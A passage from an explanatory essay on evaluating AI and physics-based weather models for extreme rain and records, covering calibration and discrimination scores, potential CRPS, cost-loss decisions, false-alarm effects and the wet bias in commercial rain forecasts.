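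Zhang and colleagues' explanation for the gap is less well supported. The AI models' shortfall grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken, which they interpret as a soft cap near the largest values in the training data. But the AI-like forecaster in the table has no cap, and its average shortfall also grows linearly, always equalling 13.5% of the outcome's departure from normal. A real cap would make the shortfall grow by nearly a full degree for every extra degree, so the slope is a better test for a cap than linearity.

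### Calibration and discrimination

A model can score badly because its forecasts contain little information, or because nobody can take them at face value. Biegert and colleagues separated the two by recalibrating the forecasts, which means replacing each one with the average of what happened after forecasts like it. The score then splits into three parts:

score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

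Uncertainty is the score for always forecasting the overall average. Discrimination is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on that score. Miscalibration is how much worse the original forecasts score than the recalibrated ones. For the ten-day example with one 60 mm storm, the MSE splits as follows.

| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
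| Smooth | 324 | 0 | 0 | 324 |
| Sharp | 324 | 84 | 270 | 510 |
| Dry | 324 | 0 | 36 | 360 |
| Alarmist | 324 | 0 | 2,916 | 3,240 |

Only the sharp forecaster has any discrimination, but its miscalibration more than cancels it.

Real forecasts seldom repeat exactly, so Biegert and colleagues used isotonic regression. It sorts the cases by forecast and averages neighbouring observed values wherever they decrease as the forecast increases. If forecasts of 10, 20, 30 and 40 mm were followed by 5, 30, 10 and 50 mm of rain, the method averages the 30 and the 10, and the recalibrated forecasts are 5, 20, 20 and 50 mm.

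When the threshold-weighted MSE for records was split this way, all four models had roughly similar discrimination, with Pangu-Weather the lowest. HRES ranked poorly at long lead times mostly because its miscalibration rose steeply with lead time, ending far above that of the AI models. But "calibrated" here means that the forecast equals the mean outcome, and Biegert and colleagues accept that a physics-based forecast need not meet that standard.

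The finding of similar discrimination also calls for some caution, because two models could match on this score even if one was much better at identifying days with a raised chance of a record. In the ten-day example, recalibration lowers the sharp forecaster's 50 mm to 20 mm. That is below the 30 mm threshold, so it no longer affects the threshold-weighted MSE, and the forecaster's discrimination drops from 84 to zero, the same as everyone else's. Similarly, the mean forecast will seldom exceed a weather record, even on days when a record is more likely.

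### Potential scores

Potential scores do not penalize miscalibration. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) proposed the potential CRPS in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* to remove the advantage that AI models gain from being scored on their training loss. Their method turns each model's single forecasts into probability distributions and then computes the ordinary CRPS. It picks the distributions with the lowest average CRPS, subject to the restriction that a higher forecast can never imply a lower chance of exceeding any amount.

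They illustrated the method with 10,000 simulated cases and forecasters who all had the same information but reported different quantities.

| Reported quantity | RMSE | MAE | Pinball loss, τ = 0.9 | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | **7.58** | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| Median | 7.75 | **5.00** | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| 90% quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | **1.43** | 3.52 |

The potential CRPS is the same for all three reports because it depends only on the order of the forecasts, which is the same in all three rows.

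*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* added the threshold weight and, unlike the two record studies above, included rain. It compared GraphCast, FuXi and HRES on 24-hour rainfall totals in 2020. For totals above the monthly record, GraphCast had the best potential score at all lead times, but its large initial advantage over HRES shrank at longer lead times.

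This result favours AI more than the US gauge study does. Loveday and Hertneky also computed potential scores, using a simpler recalibration that targets the median. For heavy rain six hours ahead, HRRR had better discrimination than GraphCast over equal areas. In the larger neighbourhoods, GraphCast had better discrimination from 24 hours on, but the differences were not statistically significant. The two results don't contradict each other, because HRRR is a different model from HRES and has a much finer grid. The global comparison also used 1.5-degree averages, in which a local cloudburst almost disappears, and took ERA5, the AI models' training data, as the truth. A check against ECMWF's operational analysis supported the results for the other variables, but couldn't cover 24-hour rainfall because that dataset didn't include it.

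The main objection is that recalibration hides real faults, as it did the alarmist's in the previous section. A model could forecast a tenth of the rain it should without changing its potential CRPS. Gneiting and colleagues call it "principally superior" to fix the loss in advance, but recommend potential scores where doing so would put the competitors on an unequal footing. They also note that weather services usually correct the output of physics-based models before publishing it, so a comparison with raw output can understate how well those models perform in practice.

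That defence depends on whether the correction works on new forecasts. The potential CRPS fits its correction to the same days it scores, so it overstates every model's skill. With only two days, any model that puts them in the right order gets a perfect score. The global comparison had 702 forecasts at each grid point. If 2020 was a typical year, only about seven of the outcomes at each point exceeded the 99th percentile, so a correction can fit those few cases partly by luck.

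*Towards Fair Comparisons* tests this for HRES and Pangu-Weather, with corrections fitted to 2018 and 2019 and applied to 2020. It covers pressure, temperature and wind, but not rain. The ranking mostly held for values beyond the 1st and 99th percentiles. However, the scores worsened by more than the gap between the two models, and for extreme pressure a day ahead they were about six times as high. The method fails for new records because its distributions contain only past values. They give a new record zero probability, so every model gets the same score. A forecaster would need a way to extend the distribution beyond the largest past value, and the score would then partly measure that extension.

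### AI models trained on probabilities

The AI models in these comparisons issue single forecasts. Zhang and colleagues did not test AI models trained on probabilistic scores, but they expect those models to perform poorly on record-breaking events too, because their training data is the same ERA5 history.

The AIFS figures in the first section are a partial answer for heavy rain. The model still forecast too few heavy falls after training on the CRPS, and switching to satellite rainfall data removed only a little more than half of the shortage.

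## Is forecasting too little rain worse than forecasting too much?

Peak-biased losses assume that forecasting too little rain does more harm than forecasting too much. Jain and colleagues state this assumption only for extreme rain and give no evidence for it, but their loss applies to every day of the monsoon. They list disaster management, farm planning and daily transport among the uses of a forecast. The assumption could be right for one of these uses and wrong for another, because the harm each error does depends on how the forecast is used.

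### The cost-loss model

Suppose someone can pay *C* to protect fully against an event that would otherwise cause a loss of *L*. If the event has probability *p*, going without protection costs *pL* on average, so protecting is cheaper on average whenever *p* exceeds *C*/*L*.

Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* works this out for the villagers in Aesop's fable. If six of them drop their work for an hour at $10 each, responding costs $60, and a wolf would otherwise take three sheep worth a total of $600, so *C*/*L* is 0.1. Not responding costs an average of $30 when the chance of a wolf is 5%, half as much as responding, and $120 when it is 20%, twice as much. The boy should therefore shout whenever he puts the chance above 10%, even though up to nine in ten of his shouts could be false alarms.

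A missed wolf costs the villagers $540 more than they needed to spend, and a false alarm costs them $60, so the miss is nine times as bad. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, calls a cost-loss ratio of one tenth typical for users of weather warnings. For these users, forecasting too little rain is therefore worse than forecasting too much in a single event.

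Over many days, the number of false alarms matters too. Stephenson considers a hazard that strikes on one day in 30, and forecasts that make the odds of a warning ten times as high on those days as on others. If the hazard causes a loss of *L* = 1 when unprotected and a day's protection costs *C* = 0.1, never protecting costs an average of 1 a month and always protecting costs 3. The average cost is lowest at a false alarm rate of 0.08. By his formulas, this rate gives a cost of about 0.81 a month and five false alarms for every hit. Someone who worries more about an exceptionally bad month than about the average cost should accept a false alarm rate of 0.23. That gives about nine false alarms for every hit and an average cost of 0.99 a month, barely less than never protecting.

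For very rare events, false alarms weigh more heavily. If the event happens on a fraction *s* of days, warnings save money on average only if the detection rate exceeds the false alarm rate by a factor of more than

*C* / (*L* − *C*) × (1 − *s*) / *s*.

The factor is 3.2 in Stephenson's example and 111 for an event that happens on one day in 1,000. Someone for whom a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm might still do best to ignore warnings of such a rare event, unless the forecasts are very good.

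### What costs does the Indian loss imply?

Planning for an amount of rain is like making one of these decisions for each millimetre. Suppose a town pays 1 for each millimetre of rain its hired pumps can remove, and each millimetre beyond that capacity does 10 of damage. Another millimetre of capacity is worth hiring if the chance of needing it is above 10%, so the town should plan for the 90% quantile. In general, if each millimetre of shortfall costs *a* more than perfect planning would have, and each millimetre of excess costs *b* more, the right quantile is *a* / (*a* + *b*). Here *a* is 10 − 1 = 9 and *b* is 1, the same ratio as in the pinball loss with τ = 0.9.

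Under the Indian loss, the ratio is about 1.5 times the square root of the shortfall, so it rises with the error.

| Shortfall (mm) | Cost of another mm of shortfall, relative to another mm of excess | Quantile for a user with that constant ratio | Equivalent *C*/*L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 4.7 to 1 | 83% | 0.17 |
| 100 | 15 to 1 | 94% | 0.06 |

These penalties are plausible for flood protection. If a forecaster must predict either a 100 mm storm or no rain, and those are the only possible outcomes, a miss adds 1,000 to the loss and a false alarm adds 100. Forecasting the storm then gives the lower expected loss once its chance exceeds one in eleven, close to Stephenson's typical ratio of one in ten. But the match is a coincidence that depends on measuring rain in millimetres. In centimetres, the same exponents would raise the threshold to 24%.

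The ratio also depends only on the size of the shortfall. Forecasting no rain when 30 mm falls and forecasting 170 mm when 200 mm falls both add 164 to the loss. The first error may do only minor harm. In the second case, the town has presumably evacuated already, and the extra 30 mm either changes little or causes water to overtop the embankment. The loss does not include such thresholds in flood damage.

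### Floods, irrigation and reservoirs

For a farmer who irrigates, forecasting too much rain can be worse than forecasting too little. Suppose a field needs 20 mm of water and the farmer pumps whatever the forecast says the rain won't supply. The crop goes short if the forecast is too high, whereas the farmer only wastes some fuel and water if it is too low. If each millimetre of shortfall costs four times as much as a millimetre of unnecessary irrigation, the farmer should count on only the 20% quantile of rain.

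On the earlier example day, with a 60% chance of no rain, a 30% chance of 10 mm and a 10% chance of 60 mm, this farmer should plan for no rain. A flood planner for whom forecasting too little rain costs 19 times as much as forecasting too much should plan for 60 mm. The expected Indian loss is lowest for a forecast of 24 mm, which is too high for the farmer and too low for the flood planner.

For a reservoir operator, the worse error may change during a season, so no fixed pair of exponents would fit the whole season. When the reservoir is nearly full, forecasting too little rain can force a sudden release that floods people downstream. When it is low, forecasting too much can lead the operator to release water to make room for rain that never comes, leaving less for farms and turbines.

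### How people grade the two errors

Sauter and Wapler (2026), in *Which forecast errors matter most?*, put the question to visitors at two open days of the German weather service, in Offenbach in 2024 and Hamburg in 2025. Posters described a leisure plan, a forecast of rain or thunderstorms, and what happened instead. Visitors graded the forecasts from 1 (excellent) to 6 (insufficient), casting 1,424 votes on eight cases. The table gives the average grades, where higher is worse.

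| What the forecast got wrong | Weather milder than expected (like a false alarm) | Weather worse than expected (like a miss) |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 3.17 | 3.69 |
| Timing | 3.19 | 3.28 |
| Intensity | 3.63 | 4.08 |
| Persistence | 3.46 | 4.35 |
| Average | 3.36 | 3.85 |

Visitors graded the miss more harshly in all four pairs, though the difference for timing is tiny. The intensity result, which is closest to the question here, looks fairly solid because neither grade differed by more than 0.03 between the two cities, while the grades for location differed by up to 0.34. Visitors disagreed most about the forecast that was too strong.

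The sample is weak because people who visit a weather service are probably more interested in weather than most. The half-grade difference is also far smaller than a nine-to-one ratio would imply. Measured from the best grade, forecasting too little intensity was about 1.2 times as bad as forecasting too much. Grades also don't measure actual harm, which is much greater in a flood than in a spoiled outing. The survey supports treating forecasts of too little rain as worse, but it offers little help in choosing an exponent.

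### Do false alarms wear out the response?

Someone who has evacuated twice for nothing may stay at home the third time. If so, a false alarm costs more than the wasted protection, and the cost-loss model understates its cost. Roulston and Smith explore this by assuming that the share of people who respond equals the probability at which the authorities warn, so if they warn at 10%, only a tenth of people respond. When protection is cheap relative to the loss, the best warning threshold then rises to about 58%. This extreme result depends on that convenient assumption and on a second one, that all forecast probabilities are equally common. When events were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduced the expected cost by less than 5%.

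The evidence on real behaviour is mixed, and much of it concerns tornadoes:

- Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people took less protective action in US counties with a higher false alarm ratio. Yet those people did not perceive more false alarms, which makes it hard to see how the alarms changed their behaviour.
- Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between the actual ratio and protective action. But the average ratio was about 87%, and for some 30% of respondents every warning in their county had been false, so there was little contrast to learn from.
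- For floods in Kyushu, Japan, *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* reports that people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to evacuate. Their perceptions were again unrelated to the actual ratio.
- For heavy-rain warnings in Chiba, near Tokyo, *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* found no significant effect of perceived false alarms.

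Places with many false alarms differ in other ways, so surveys like these can't easily isolate the effect. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) avoided the problem by randomly assigning people in the UK to different forecasting systems in an online game. Players decided how much to pay for protection against extreme seasons. Those who had seen many false alarms offered less after a warning, and those who had seen many misses offered more, with or without a warning. Both effects were small compared with that of the probability stated in the forecast.

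Some effect therefore seems likely, but probably a modest one. US tornado forecasters have nevertheless acted on it. Trainor and colleagues cite an analysis by Simmons and Sutter that linked high false alarm ratios to 29 to 40% more casualties. Lim and colleagues report that since 2012 both the false alarm ratio and the detection rate have fallen, as forecasters put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes the same tradeoff. These forecasters moved in the opposite direction to the one a peak-biased loss rewards.

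### The wet bias

Commercial forecasters have sometimes overstated the chance of rain without using a formal loss function. Bickel and Kim (2008) checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 places in the United States in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*. When the company gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, its most common figure, rain fell only 5.5% of the time. Across all same-day forecasts from April to September, the average stated chance was 26%, but rain fell in 18% of cases.

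Nate Silver writes, in a book passage quoted on the economics site Econlib, that this wet bias is probably deliberate and is worst in forecasts aimed at consumers. The usual explanation is that customers resent unexpected rain more than carrying an umbrella they didn't need, which would fit the German grades. Bickel and Kim point instead to the company's software, which adjusted the probability after forecasters edited a description such as "partly cloudy". The software seems to have treated all chances below 30% as much the same.

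On average, the bias did not last. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, analysed nearly 13 million forecasts from three providers between 2008 and 2010. The Weather Channel's average stated chance of rain was slightly below the observed frequency, although its forecasts for eight and nine days ahead were still too wet. The earlier bias is therefore poor evidence of what customers want.

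If a forecaster raises the forecast chance of rain because misses are worse than false alarms, and users also allow for that difference, it is counted twice. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 who saw the 20% forecast would have paid 10 to protect every 100 at risk. The true chance was 5.5%, so going without protection would have cost only 5.5 on average.

### Who should apply the costs?

Many weather forecasters, like Granger, conclude that they should issue honest probabilities and let users weigh the costs. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* sets out this approach for ECMWF's ensemble, a set of alternative forecasts that gives users a probability to compare with their own *C*/*L*. Keith and Mason found that airport forecasts lose considerable economic value when forecasters reduce them to yes or no. People may also respond better to probabilities. Insurance Journal's *How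 ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes research by LeClerc and Joslyn in which people trusted and followed weather warnings more when the warnings included a probability.

The opposing view is also reasonable. Few households could state their cost-loss ratio, and Sauter and Wapler note that some people take a 30% chance of rain to mean rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. A siren is either on or off, so someone has to decide when to sound it, and that decision weighs misses against false alarms even if nobody writes the weights down.

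Building one set of costs into the loss function makes sense for a forecast with a single known purpose, but much less for a national forecast with many uses. A farmer can't recover a sensible irrigation figure from a single number that has been raised for flood safety, especially when the size of the increase varies from day to day. A flood agency that receives probabilities can still warn at 10%, and it can change that threshold without retraining the model when costs change or people stop responding to warnings.
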